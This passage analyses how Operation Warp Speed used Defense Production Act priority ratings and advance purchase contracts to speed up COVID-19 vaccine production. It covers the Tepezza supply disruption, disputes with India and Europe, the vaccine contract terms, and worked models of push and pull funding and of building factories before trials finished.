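Buyers with rated orders can ask the government for "special priorities assistance" if they cannot get what they need or if their orders conflict with one another. They must show that the need is urgent and that they have tried to solve the problem themselves. Officials can find another supplier, help place an order or decide which delivery goes first. Officials may decline to help a company that is seeking a better price or an advantage over a competitor.

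For vaccines this was close to daily work, though the rules describe it as an occasional need. Bown cites the chief executive of MilliporeSigma, a large supplier of vaccine materials, who said in January 2021 that his company was in almost daily contact with "colonels and majors". Together with the vaccine makers, they decided who should get scarce materials first. Logistics staff managed each rating with the company and its suppliers, although Gillette said people imagined that "everything magically runs itself" once the government approved one.

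Military officers also provided help that a priority rating could not secure. Paul Mango, the HHS official, recalled that General Perna sent military aircraft to France, Germany and Belgium for specialized equipment, which saved weeks of ocean shipping. Some of the speed that people credit to the Act probably came from this kind of help.

If ordinary ratings do not settle a conflict, the government can issue a directive. The company must obey it ahead of every other order, but cannot pass it on to suppliers unless the directive allows this. Bown points out that this can make a directive harder to carry out than a DO order, because the company gets no priority when it buys parts.

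The government may go further and allocate a material, which means deciding who gets it. HHS may do this only when ratings cannot secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the normal economy. Controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market also requires the president's approval.

A company that breaks or delays another contract because it obeyed a rating owes no damages, even if a court later strikes down the rule it followed. The maximum penalty for willfully disobeying is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, and the government can ask a court to order compliance. The fine is trivial for a large manufacturer. The protection from damages is probably more useful than the penalties, because it lets a supplier put government orders first without fear of being sued by other customers.

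### Who received ratings, and when

Federal agencies placed 73 priority ratings on pandemic contracts and orders between March 2020 and September 2021, according to GAO. Of these, 17 were for vaccines and therapeutics (treatments such as laboratory-made antibodies), and 20 were for vaccine supplies such as vials, syringes and manufacturing equipment. The other 36 were for diagnostics and for medical supplies such as ventilators and respirators.

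Fourteen of the 17 ratings for vaccines and therapeutics came in the second half of 2020. Ratings for supplies were more spread out, with three by the end of June 2020, nine in the next six months and eight in the first half of 2021.

The six vaccine companies received their priority ratings at different times. Bown's list of contracts gives dates for five of them but not for Sanofi. DVIDS reported on December 31 that all six had ratings.

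| Company | Production or purchase contract | DO rating | Days between | Rating withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novavax | July 6, 2020 | September 10, 2020 | 66 | June 4, 2021 |
| Pfizer | July 21, 2020 | December 22, 2020 | 154 | No |
| Sanofi | July 30, 2020 | By December 31, 2020 | Unknown | June 4, 2021 |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 5, 2020 | September 21, 2020 | 47 | No |
| Moderna | August 11, 2020 | September 8, 2020 | 28 | No |
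| AstraZeneca | October 28, 2020 | October 28, 2020 | 0 | June 4, 2021 |

AstraZeneca's zero is misleading, because the company had been receiving federal money for development and manufacturing since May 20, more than five months before its rating. These delays mattered because a rating added to an existing order counts only from the day the supplier receives the change. Companies that bought materials in August without a rating therefore had no priority over other customers.

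Pfizer refused a rated contract in July and did all its basic American production in its own plants in Missouri, Massachusetts and Michigan. To make room, it moved production of some existing medicines to outside contractors. Pfizer was the first company to win authorization, which shows that a vaccine maker with enough plants of its own could manage the early stages without a rating.

But by mid-December Pfizer's chief executive was publicly asking for the government's help. Bown suggests Pfizer may have run short because the other vaccines had priority access to the same materials. If so, the ratings created some of the need for more ratings, because a company without one had to wait behind competitors that had them.

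By refusing a rating, Pfizer also left the government with less information. The five rated companies' contracts gave officials a view of development or manufacturing, but Pfizer's did not let a federal official observe production inside the plant. Bown thinks officials may not have known who Pfizer's suppliers were until it signed the rated contract in December.

Companies generally thought the ratings worked. Vaccine manufacturers told GAO that ratings helped them keep a steady flow of supplies, and most of the other industry representatives credited them with faster deliveries. These companies had benefited from the ratings, however, and nobody has measured how many days the ratings saved or how many extra doses resulted.

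### Tepezza and other products that lost their place

When one order moves up, others have to wait. The best-documented case involves Tepezza, then the only FDA-approved drug for thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that can threaten sight. Horizon Therapeutics sold the drug, and Catalent put it into vials. Catalent was also Moderna's fill-finish contractor and was working for Johnson & Johnson.

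In December 2020 the manufacturer Catalent canceled production slots that it had guaranteed by contract to Horizon Therapeutics. Horizon told investors that government orders under the Defense Production Act had "dramatically restricted" the capacity available for its drug Tepezza. Horizon's shares fell by as much as 10 percent that day, according to Bloomberg's *Horizon Falls as U.S. Vaccine Production Crunch Hits Drug Supply*. Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed* identified the site as Bloomington, Indiana, but could not establish which vaccine had been given the slots.

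Catalent had little choice, because Horizon's order was unrated and its guarantee could not override a rated order. The Act also protected Catalent from a claim for damages. CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* estimated that about 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months. The shortage ended around the start of April 2021, when the FDA let Horizon make more vials, according to Healio's *Horizon receives authorization to increase Tepezza production* (2021).

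The full harm to other patients is unknown. Bown notes that nobody has published how many contracts companies broke because of the Act. One COVID-19 vaccine manufacturer warned GAO that ratings could restrict supplies for other lifesaving products, such as seasonal flu vaccine. Some displacement would have happened anyway, as Pfizer's transfer of its older medicines to contractors shows. But Pfizer planned that transfer, whereas Horizon lost its slots in the same month it warned of a shortage.

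From the spring of 2020, officials from several departments met to discuss in advance how ratings might affect other users of the same materials. They considered whether rating liquid oxygen for hospitals would leave water treatment plants or space launch sites short. They also met several times about resin, which is used in both syringes and fire hoses and was scarce after storms in Texas and Louisiana. HHS wrote a template for assessing the side effects of each rating request.

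### The dispute with India and Europe

Many foreign vaccine plants depended on American materials and equipment. After the Biden administration announced in February 2021 that it was extending Pfizer's priority rating, manufacturers abroad objected. In April the head of the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine, accused the United States of an "export embargo". The chief executives of Biological E., another Indian manufacturer, and CureVac, a German one, also complained. French President Emmanuel Macron accused the United States of banning exports of vaccine ingredients.

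Novavax's chief executive raised the same problem, even though Novavax had an American rating. That rating could help only with its orders for the US government.

Bown calls the accusation of an export ban factually incorrect, since American suppliers were still exporting. He says the main problem was a worldwide surge in demand for specialized materials that few companies made. American officials had also pointed to demand. Gillette said in December 2020 that the companies were "competing in a crowded space", and Durant said the country had begun without the capacity to make vaccines at the scale and speed required.

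That answer explains why materials were scarce, but not which manufacturers went short. Six American supply networks had a legal right to be served before foreign factories that bought from the same American suppliers. It was wrong to call this a ban, but a plant in India could reasonably blame the ratings for part of its wait. We can't tell how much without the suppliers' order books. The Serum Institute still produced 40 percent more doses in 2021 than all American plants combined.

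The problem was worse because officials lacked the kind of information about factories in Europe and India that they had about American plants, whose needs they knew from working with them every day. They began working with the European Commission in March 2021 and with India in April, and sent some materials to the Serum Institute and CureVac.

On June 4, 2021, the government removed the ratings from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi. Bown says the foreign complaints contributed to the decision. It was also an easy concession because the FDA had not authorized any of the three vaccines. For months, though, their makers had the same priority for scarce materials as Moderna and Johnson & Johnson. Bown doubts that the rationing was efficient, partly because the officials who directed materials to vaccine makers were separate from the FDA, which judged whether each vaccine worked.

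A rating has limited force outside the United States. The government can contract with an American company that has factories abroad, but it cannot bind a foreign company's suppliers in the same way. In April 2020, for example, it used the Defense Production Act to make 3M, an American company, ship 167 million respirators from its plants in China.

### Prices and the supply of inputs

Bown also argues that ratings may have given suppliers less incentive to expand. In an ordinary shortage, prices rise, which discourages less urgent buyers and makes it more profitable to build another production line. But a supplier is not allowed to charge a rated customer more than it would for a comparable unrated order. If suppliers expected the system to last and thought their fixed prices were too low, they had less to gain from adding capacity.

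The rule forbids only discrimination against rated orders, so as worded it let a supplier raise prices for everyone. But the supplier could not charge extra for going first, even to a vaccine company that would gladly have paid. A general increase would have hurt long-standing customers and risked accusations of profiteering. The argument is plausible for suppliers with many rated orders, but Bown offers no data on prices or canceled investments and says only that the effect "may" have occurred.

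Manufacturers did wait months for some supplies. ABEC makes bioreactors (the tanks in which manufacturers grow cells) and the disposable bags that line them. An ABEC vice president told Sarah Kominek of Plastics News that in May 2021 the company needed 16 to 18 weeks to supply a bag, and that many of its customers reported waiting 10 to 12 months. Vaccine plants could not use those bioreactors until the bags arrived.

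Much of this can be explained without the price rule. Demand for such specialized goods was likely to collapse after the pandemic, so a supplier that built a new line might never recover the cost. Some vaccine companies also concentrated their demand. AstraZeneca aimed to use the same equipment and materials in all 20 plants making its vaccine, according to Pall, a supplier in the vaccine's consortium. This made the product more consistent but left fewer companies able to supply the plants.

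Suppliers invested despite the price rule. MilliporeSigma announced a $47 million upgrade in December 2020, Pall a $114 million expansion in January 2021, and Thermo Fisher a $100 million plant that September. The first American vaccines were already authorized or about to be when the companies announced these projects. Higher prices might have led them to invest sooner.

The government could have solved the problem more directly by paying suppliers to expand, as it did with one company, Cytiva, in an October 2020 agreement for bioreactors and related supplies. Officials called Cytiva "the primary supplier" to many of the companies working on vaccines with the government. The $32 million contract paid for new capacity and carried a priority rating, which could help Cytiva get what it needed to build that capacity.

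Bown considers the contract helpful but probably too small. He puts the government's 2020 contracts with the six vaccine companies at $18 billion, more than 500 times the value of this one. Cytiva and Pall also belonged to the same corporate group, so a large part of the supply chain depended on one owner. Another supplier, Meissner Filtration Products, received a further $13 million in April 2021.

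Officials would have struggled to do much better in October, because nobody had made messenger RNA vaccines on a commercial scale and nobody could be sure which ingredients would run short. The government had found it easier to fund glass vials and syringes, which are much the same for every vaccine. The fatty particles that carry messenger RNA were among the materials that later ran critically short. To predict this, officials would have needed detailed knowledge of Moderna's and Pfizer's suppliers, but Moderna had held a priority rating for only a month and Pfizer did not have one.

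### What a rating changes

Suppose a factory makes 10 bioreactor bags a week and already has unrated orders for 80 when a vaccine company orders 20. Without a rating, the company receives its last bag in week 10. With a DO rating and an early enough delivery date, it has all 20 by the end of week 2, but the other customers finish in week 10 instead of week 8 because the factory still makes only 10 bags a week.

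If a second vaccine company places a rated order for 20 bags with a slightly later delivery date, it waits until week 4. If all 100 bags are on DO orders, the rating no longer gives any buyer an advantage, and the supplier fills the orders by delivery date. A DX rating would move one buyer ahead, again by delaying the others.

A rating can still raise the output of the product the government cares about. If a vaccine plant is idle because it lacks one filter, giving it a filter meant for a less urgent customer may produce many more doses. The country then has more vaccine and less of something else, such as Tepezza, but the same number of filters. The gain is largest when the missing part is cheap, the plant waiting for it is valuable and most of the supplier's other orders are unrated.

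N95 masks show the difference between getting priority for existing supply and increasing production. HHS and FEMA placed priority ratings on orders for more than 800 million of them. Over the same period, American production rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021. GAO attributes that growth to investment, with four federal projects adding more than 50 million masks a month and manufacturers' own spending helping to provide the rest.

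Ratings did not solve the shortage of meltblown fabric, the filter material used in those masks and in ventilators. One mask company told GAO that its rating had gotten it enough fabric to deliver on time. But an HHS official said more than ten rated companies were trying to buy the fabric at the same time, and the department had to help them find other suppliers and other ways of making it.

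## Advance purchase commitments: what the contracts paid for and when

A priority rating could get a vaccine company its filters sooner, but it did not provide money or guarantee a customer. The program's purchase contracts could do both, though the amount of money and the strength of the guarantee varied by company.

### Why a company might not build

Suppose a company must spend $1 billion on research, trials and a specialized plant to make 100 million doses, and each dose then costs $2 to produce. It needs $12 a dose to break even. Once the plant exists, a government that is the only large buyer can offer $3. The company will accept, because $3 still covers the cost of making the dose and refusing would not recover the $1 billion. A company that foresees this will not build the plant. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and *The WTO and Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience during a Pandemic*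 (Bown 2023) gives it as one reason why companies develop too few vaccines.

The remedy is a binding promise to buy, made before the company spends its money. If the government has already contracted to pay $12, it cannot later insist on $3. Around 2000, the economist Michael Kremer and others proposed a version called an advance market commitment, meant for diseases such as malaria that mostly affect poor countries. Donors commit to buying a total quantity of vaccine from any company whose product meets a set standard. A pilot program later applied this to a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia.

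Operation Warp Speed made its purchase commitments to six named companies rather than leaving them open to any company. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) points out that an open commitment can make companies compete on quality and speed. In a pandemic, however, another country can offer a slightly higher price and take the doses.

Hold-up was probably a smaller danger in 2020 than the theory suggests. Ahuja and colleagues argue that any company with a working vaccine could have expected to sell it for at least as much without an advance contract. The contracts mainly offered certainty. Some governments had withdrawn funding as the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009–10 faded, leaving companies with costs they could not recover. A signed order may also have helped companies borrow and get suppliers to cooperate.

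The United States appears to have honored its commitments, which gives companies more reason to trust future ones. Bown finds that it met its obligations to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, although the FDA had authorized none of their vaccines by the end of 2021.

But a fixed price does little to reward speed. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, give the example of a company with an order to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each. It earns $40 billion whether it takes a month or a year, but finishing in a month requires twelve times the capacity. They put the price of COVID-19 vaccines at $6 to $40 per course (the full set of doses for one person) and estimate that the capacity to make one course a year was worth about $6,200 to the world.

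### Push and pull funding

Push funding pays for inputs such as trials and plants, whether or not the vaccine works, while pull funding pays only for vaccine that the company delivers.

Ahuja and colleagues compare the two with an example. Two companies can each build a plant for 100 million doses at a cost of $400 million, or $4 a dose. One has a 20 percent chance of success and the other 5 percent. Push funding for both plants costs $800 million. Under pull funding, each company needs a price high enough to make up for the chance of earning nothing:

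price needed = plant cost per dose ÷ chance of success

The stronger company needs $20 a dose and the weaker one $80. If the government can offer each company its own price, its expected bill is $800 million, the same as with push funding. If it must offer both $80, the expected bill rises to $2 billion, because the stronger company would be paid four times what it needs. The extra cost comes from the companies' low chances of success and from the government's inability to tell which company is stronger. A company with a 95 percent chance of success would need only $4.21 a dose.

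Push funding has its own weaknesses. A company spending the government's money has little reason to control costs or abandon a failing project, and companies with no realistic chance of success may apply. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommended that governments pay 85 percent of the cost of capacity up front. Companies would risk the rest in return for a bonus on doses delivered soon after approval.

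### The six contracts

From March to November 2020, the government awarded the six companies an estimated $12.8 billion for an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). The production awards in the table account for $8.75 billion of that. Much of the rest paid for development, including trials.

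| Company | Date (2020) | Value | Doses | When the government paid | Terms for ending the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July | $1.95 billion | 100 million | On delivery, after authorization or licensing | No-cost settlement, expected within 30 days of notice |
| Novavax | July | $1.6 billion | 100 million | At milestones, before authorization | Negotiated payment for work done |
| Sanofi | July | $1.8 billion | 100 million | At milestones, before authorization | Negotiated payment for work done |
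| Johnson & Johnson | August | $1 billion | 100 million | At milestones, before authorization | Full price for finished doses, part of the price for unfinished ones |
| Moderna | August | $1.2 billion | 100 million | At milestones, before authorization | Government could cancel if authorization failed, or for its own convenience |
| AstraZeneca | October | $1.2 billion | 100 million | At milestones, before authorization | Payment for the share of work done, plus reasonable closing costs |

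Only Pfizer's contract was pure pull funding. The other five companies could be paid for reaching agreed production stages before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. Although officials described all six contracts as purchases, Ahuja and colleagues classify the 2020 deals as primarily push funding.

The cancellation terms limited what the government could lose. For instance, if Johnson & Johnson had stopped development halfway through production, the government would have owed the full price only for doses already made. Defense officials told GAO that such terms let them increase or reduce their reliance on each company as they learned about its vaccine.

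The prices are hard to compare directly because the vaccines required different numbers of doses. Johnson & Johnson's single dose cost $10 per person, while Pfizer's two doses cost $39.

Officials also prepared for the possibility that a company would stop making its vaccine or go bankrupt. Every company except Pfizer agreed that, if either happened, it would license its formula and know-how so that another manufacturer could supply the government. This protection did not apply if a company had quality problems, raised its price in a later contract or made too little vaccine. Officials recognized that moving production to another company might take so long that buying a different vaccine would be better.

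### Moderna's price

Moderna's August contract set a price of $12.25 a dose for the first 100 million doses, or $1.225 billion. It added $3.00 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021. The FDA did so on December 18, which brought the price to $15.25 and the total to $1.525 billion.

The bonus was worth up to $300 million, but it probably saved little time. Moderna's main trial had already begun when the company signed, and the trial could not finish without enough infections and two months of follow-up. The bonus also depended on the date of authorization, so Moderna earned nothing extra for being six weeks early or for having more doses ready. Ahuja and colleagues proposed a bonus for early deliveries, which a manufacturer has more control over.

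The contract also gave the government four options, each a right but not a duty to buy another 100 million doses at $16.50 a dose. If the vaccine had failed, officials could have let all four lapse. Because it worked, they could buy more at a price set before Moderna knew how badly the country would need its product. A seller can also hold up a buyer that comes to depend on it as one of a few successful suppliers, and the fixed price limited that risk.

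Officials ordered 100 million more doses from Moderna on December 11, 2020, a week before its vaccine was authorized, then another 100 million in February 2021 and 200 million in June. In Bown's list of contracts, these orders cost between $16.50 and $17.50 a dose, while Pfizer's price rose from $19.50 in July 2020 to about $24.35 a year later.

### Agreements outside the usual rules

Some of the awards, including Pfizer's in July and AstraZeneca's in October, were "other transaction agreements". These free an agency from most standard federal purchasing rules, so it can negotiate terms case by case.

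Officials told GAO that they needed a different approach for each company because the vaccines and the companies' manufacturing capabilities were at different stages. The government and the companies also had to negotiate intellectual property rights. Pfizer's agreement gave the government no "march-in" rights, the power to have other manufacturers use an invention that federal money helped create.

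The time saved by these agreements may have been modest. Moderna's award was an ordinary contract, and officials signed it only 21 days after Pfizer's agreement, though the comparison is rough because talks with each company may have started at different times. Officials adapted the standard terms for speed, for example by shortening the period for which the government could halt work from 90 days to 30. They also used ordinary contracts to buy more doses from AstraZeneca in October and from Pfizer in December. Acquisition officials credited access to senior leaders with saving months, and they had that access whichever type of award they used.

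### What Pfizer's success shows

Pfizer is the closest thing the program has to a comparison case. It took no American money for development, refused a priority rating until December 2020, and would have received nothing from its July contract if its vaccine had failed. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine first, a week before Moderna's.

A company could develop a COVID-19 vaccine in 11 months without American push funding. Pfizer and Moderna started their main trials on the same day, so federal development money did not get Moderna to authorization any sooner than Pfizer, which received none.

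But Pfizer turned down help because it could afford to. It had announced in May that it would spend $150 million to make room for the vaccine in its own plants, whereas Moderna had no commercial plants. Pfizer's success is therefore weak evidence of how the other companies would have done without help.

Public money also supported Pfizer's vaccine. Its German partner, BioNTech, received €475 million from the European Union and the German government for manufacturing and late-stage trials. Pfizer itself had a guaranteed order from the US government six days before its main trial began.

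That order alone probably did not persuade Pfizer to invest. In Ahuja and colleagues' model, as of August 2020, a leading messenger RNA vaccine had a 21.6 percent chance of success. At those odds, a promise of $19.50 a dose had an expected value of about $4.21 a dose, or $421 million for the whole order. Pfizer must have thought its chances were better, or expected large sales beyond the first contract.

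By the end of February 2021, American plants had provided the government with 55 million doses of Moderna's vaccine and 48 million of Pfizer's, according to Bown. Moderna had never sold a product before, yet it slightly outproduced one of the world's largest drugmakers. If Moderna could have delivered nothing without federal support, Operation Warp Speed's push funding accounts for just over half of the early messenger RNA vaccine supply. The true share is probably smaller, because Moderna might have found other investors or a larger partner.

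The awards to Moderna on Bown's list through June 2021 total about $9.6 billion for 500 million doses, or $19.29 a dose including the cost of trials. Pfizer's first 500 million doses cost $21.68 each. The lower price for Moderna's doses fits the theory that a buyer who takes on more of the risk should pay less.

However, a government that uses push funding also pays for failures. The US government's 2020 awards to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi were worth up to $5.3 billion. Adding all of that to the cost of Moderna's doses would raise it to about $30 each. The awards served as insurance, since nobody in the summer of 2020 knew which vaccines would fail.

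### Why Europe and India overtook the United States

European plants overtook American ones in total output of the main Western vaccines in May 2021, and Indian plants did the same in June. India had made 1.6 billion doses by the end of the year, against 1 billion in the United States. These estimates come from Airfinity, a data company that counts deliveries by the country where the active material was made.

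This was partly because the three companies without American authorization contributed little or nothing to American output, and contamination closed the plant making Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Shortages of materials held back the rest. But Pfizer and Moderna had working vaccines and plenty of foreign customers, yet both expanded much more in Europe than in the United States. European plants supplied nearly three times as many doses of Pfizer's vaccine as American plants did.

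The American contracts encouraged this. They reserved the first doses made in the United States for the government, and companies did not know when they could export. The government had also promised Pfizer not to resell its doses. Companies that wanted to serve other countries therefore had good reason to set up separate supply chains abroad. More than half of the American output eventually went to other countries, but by then the companies had chosen where to expand.

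The contracts also paid for doses, which is different from paying for capacity. If a plant makes 10 million doses a week and already has orders for 200 million, a new customer that orders 100 million waits 20 weeks for its first dose, and everyone who orders later waits 10 weeks longer. If that customer instead pays for a second production line of the same size, it has all its doses 10 weeks after the line opens, and the line can then serve someone else.

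Bown argues that the first American contracts indirectly paid for capacity, because a company that must deliver 100 million doses by a fixed date has to build enough capacity to do so. Later orders had less effect. Pfizer said it would be making 13 million doses a week by mid-March 2021, and its third 100 million doses, due in June and July, required only about 11.5 million a week. Such an order extends production but gives the company no reason to expand its plant.

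Delivery dates are also hard to enforce. AstraZeneca delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it owed the European Union by the agreed date. The EU sued for €10 per dose per day of delay. The judge instead gave the company more time and capped the penalty at €10 per dose, however long the delay.

In early 2021 the government could have offered Pfizer or Moderna a new contract conditional on expanding production capacity. The companies had little reason to expand as much on their own, because much of the new capacity would sit idle once the pandemic ended. In July the government placed a $3.5 billion order with Pfizer for 500 million doses for poorer countries. But Bown notes that the order came late and did not appear to require any increase in capacity, so it waited behind earlier orders. He adds that the companies' large profits would have made further subsidies unpopular.

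Whether the slower growth counts as a failure depends on the goal. The program's goal was to vaccinate Americans, and its contracts had secured enough doses for that by the summer of 2021. The contracts were much less suited to supplying the world, or to leaving the country with a larger vaccine industry.

### Whether the program spent enough

Ahuja and colleagues estimated that in August 2020, before any trial had succeeded, the United States should have paid for capacity for 27 vaccine candidates, at a cost of $55.5 billion and with an expected benefit of $301.7 billion. The actual program backed six candidates and cost $18 billion.

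In the model, a vaccine succeeds only if several conditions all hold. The model assumes a 90 percent chance that a COVID-19 vaccine is possible at all, 60 percent that messenger RNA works as a technology, 80 percent that the particular type of messenger RNA vaccine works, and 50 percent that a given candidate in phase 3 succeeds. Multiplying these gives the 21.6 percent chance for a leading messenger RNA vaccine. No candidate had more than a 28.8 percent chance, so a government needs many candidates to be reasonably sure of one success. The best five gave a 71 percent chance of at least one success, and the best 15 gave 86 percent.

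The recommended plants could have made 462 million courses a month if every candidate had succeeded, far more than the country needed. Because most candidates would fail, the expected usable capacity was only 98 million courses a month. Building all the plants would have cost $55.5 billion, assuming $10 for each course of yearly capacity. That sum covers only capacity, whereas the $18 billion also paid for trials and doses, so the gap in capacity was probably wider than the threefold gap in spending.

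In early 2021 Ahuja and colleagues also compared three levels of investment before approval, counting only the vaccines that regulators had by then approved:

| Investment before approval | Yearly capacity for approved vaccines | Benefit to the United States | Vaccination complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | October 2021 |
| Actual | 450 million courses | $390 billion | July 2021 |
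| Recommended | 1.05 billion courses | $557 billion | March 2021 |

On these figures, the actual program gained three months and 70 percent of the possible benefit. The three months is the model's standard assumption about how much sooner capacity becomes available when it is built early, not a measurement.

Finishing by March also looks optimistic. A yearly capacity of 1.05 billion courses means about 175 million doses a month for a two-dose vaccine. Companies released about 35 million a month until mid-February, and they were already competing for scarce materials. More money might have raised the price of those materials faster than it raised output. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that many industry experts believed supply had hard limits. They reply that capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded early forecasts, and that Pfizer said investing in its supply chain earlier could have sped up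 expansion.

The ideal number of candidates depends heavily on what capacity costs. It falls from 27 to 18 if the price doubles to $20 per yearly course, and to 12, still twice the number the program chose, if the price reaches $40.

Athey and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original estimate, discuss whether it was too high. Five of the six companies eventually won authorization in the United States or Europe, so officials may have had information about the candidates that the model did not include. But the model counted a vaccine as successful only if the company could also make it in quantity and on time. By that standard, Pfizer and Moderna clearly succeeded, and Johnson & Johnson only partly succeeded. The model's odds imply fewer than two successes among six candidates, so it was not far off.

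These economists were also judging their own advice, since some of them had publicly urged the government before the program began to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates. By their own figures, the exact amount matters less than that advice suggests. Athey and colleagues report that half the recommended budget, about $28 billion spent on 18 candidates, would have brought 91 percent of the net benefit. That is roughly one and a half times what the government spent on six candidates.

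## Building factories before the vaccines were proven

The up-front money in five of the six contracts let companies prepare factories and make vaccine while their trials were still running. Bown explains that because most vaccine trials fail, a drug company usually waits for the phase 3 result before it pays to find a building, fit it out and start production.

Companies always make some batches of a vaccine during development to show that their production process works, because the FDA reviews that process before it licenses the vaccine, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) points out. In 2020 they went much further and prepared to make hundreds of millions of doses that might never be authorized.

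### How overlapping saves time

If each step waits for the one before it, the time to the first usable doses is a sum:

time in sequence = trials + plant + first production

If work on the plant starts when the trials start, the doses are ready once the slower of two chains has finished:

time with overlap = the longer of (trials) and (plant + first production)

The plant and the first production run stay in one chain because nobody can make vaccine in an unfinished factory.

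Suppose the trials take 18 months: 4 for the early trials, 6 to review the data and 8 for phase 3. Building the plant takes 12 months and the first production run takes 3.

| Schedule | Trials | Plant and first production | Months to first usable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Plant starts with the trials | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Same, with the data review cut to three weeks | 12.7 | 15 | 15 |

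The last row is based on a company that told GAO it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but took three weeks in 2020. In the example, the shorter review takes 5.3 months off the trials but brings the vaccine only 3 months closer, because the plant now takes longer than the trials. Speeding up the trials further would not bring the vaccine any closer unless the plant also sped up. Something similar happened in 2020, when trials set the schedule until December and manufacturing set it afterwards.

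The factories of Lonza, Moderna's contractor, provide a rough measure of what early money achieved. Bown and Bollyky (2021), in *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic*, compare Lonza's production in the United States and Switzerland. Lonza signed a ten-year agreement with Moderna on May 1, 2020. Its New Hampshire line, which the US government helped pay for, could make 100 million doses a year and began large-scale production in 2020. Three Swiss lines of the same size, meant for other markets, had not yet produced any vaccine by early January 2021. Bown and Bollyky attribute the lag to the apparent lack of public money for building factories before the vaccine was proven.

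This comparison is better than most because the company and the vaccine were the same. But the Swiss project was three times as large, and its first production line was expected to start within days, so the subsidy may have saved only a few months.

One company also told GAO that the fast schedule left it no time to find the lowest dose that worked. It chose a dose that people could tolerate and that had the best chance of protecting them, knowing that this might be more than they needed. If half the dose had worked as well, the same bulk material would have vaccinated twice as many people.

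### When building early pays

Let f be the probability that the vaccine fails, C the cost of the plant, m the number of months saved by building early, and L the loss from each month of delay. A company that waits for the trial result pays C only if the vaccine works. A company that builds early pays C in either case, so it wastes C with probability f. In return, it gains m months with probability 1 − f. Building early is worthwhile if

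(1 − f) × m × L > f × C

Dividing both sides by (1 − f) × C gives another way to read the condition:

(m × L) ÷ C > f ÷ (1 − f)

The right-hand side is the odds of failure. The months saved must be worth more than the cost of the plant if the odds are even, and more than three times that cost if the odds are three to one against the vaccine.

The next table applies this to a $400 million plant that saves three months.

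| Chance that the vaccine fails | Odds of failure | Value of a month at which building early breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 78.4% | 3.63 | $484 million |
| 50% | 1.00 | $133 million |
| 20% | 0.25 | $33 million |
| 5% | 0.05 | $7 million |

The first row uses the odds of success that Ahuja and colleagues gave a leading messenger RNA vaccine in August 2020. At those odds, a company that expected to earn an extra $100 million for each month of earlier sales would wait to build. A government should also count other losses, including deaths and closed businesses. Ahuja and colleagues valued the three months that the program gained at $390 billion, or $130 billion a month. A plant that contributed one percent of that would be worth $1.3 billion a month, well above the break-even figure. So it could make sense for the public to pay for a factory that a company would reasonably delay.

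The amount at risk can be smaller than C. Moderna's first federal contract, in April 2020, set milestones at which officials would decide whether to continue, so a failure would not have cost the whole sum. Sanofi delayed large-scale manufacturing after its disappointing first trial and had not started putting vaccine into vials by March 2021. A plant that can switch to another product also keeps some share s of its value, which reduces the right-hand side of the condition to f × (1 − s) × C.

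The condition also assumes that the plant works. If q is the chance that the plant delivers usable vaccine on time, the left-hand side shrinks to q × (1 − f) × m × L. Planners in 2020 could easily have treated q as close to 1, but at one important plant it was far lower.

### Backing several vaccines at once

Spreading the money over several candidates makes at least one success more likely. If each of n candidates succeeds with probability p, and their fates are unrelated, then

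chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Six candidates, each with a 21.6 percent chance of success, would have a 77 percent chance of producing at least one success if their outcomes were independent. However, vaccines that use the same technology tend to fail together. Ahuja and colleagues got 21.6 percent by multiplying the probabilities of four conditions. Messenger RNA vaccines of the same type share the first three, which have a 43.2 percent chance of all being met. Only the fourth, with a 50 percent chance, is specific to each candidate. Six candidates of one type would therefore have a 42.5 percent chance of producing at least one success, and adding more could never raise that above 43.2 percent.

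The program instead backed two candidates in each of three technologies. If every technology had the same odds as messenger RNA, which is a simplification, the chance of at least one success would be

0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.48 × 0.75)^3] = 66 percent

Here 0.9 is the chance that a COVID-19 vaccine is possible at all, 0.48 is the chance that a technology and the chosen type of it both work, and 0.75 is the chance that at least one of two candidates then succeeds. Variety raised the chance of success from 42.5 to 66 percent without adding any candidates. The simple formula still overestimates the chance of success, and the error grows with the number of candidates. It gives 97 percent for 15 candidates, while the economists' model gave 86 percent for the best 15.

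### Where the factories came from

Experts told GAO that most vaccine plants were already busy before the pandemic. Companies had to create new capacity or take it from other products. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) lists who was making the six vaccines for the American market in March 2021.

| Vaccine | Bulk drug substance | Fill-finish |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | Its own plants | Its own plants |
| Moderna | Lonza | Baxter, Catalent |
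| Johnson & Johnson | Emergent | Catalent, Grand River, PCI |
| AstraZeneca | Emergent | AMRI, PCI |
| Novavax | AGC Biologics, Fujifilm | Jubilant HollisterStier, Par |
| Sanofi | Fujifilm | Not started |

Several of the six vaccines relied on the same contractors. Emergent made the bulk material for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at one plant in Baltimore, Fujifilm worked for Novavax and Sanofi, and Catalent filled vials for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson. Officials had spread the scientific risk across technologies, but trouble at one contractor could still delay two vaccines that worked.

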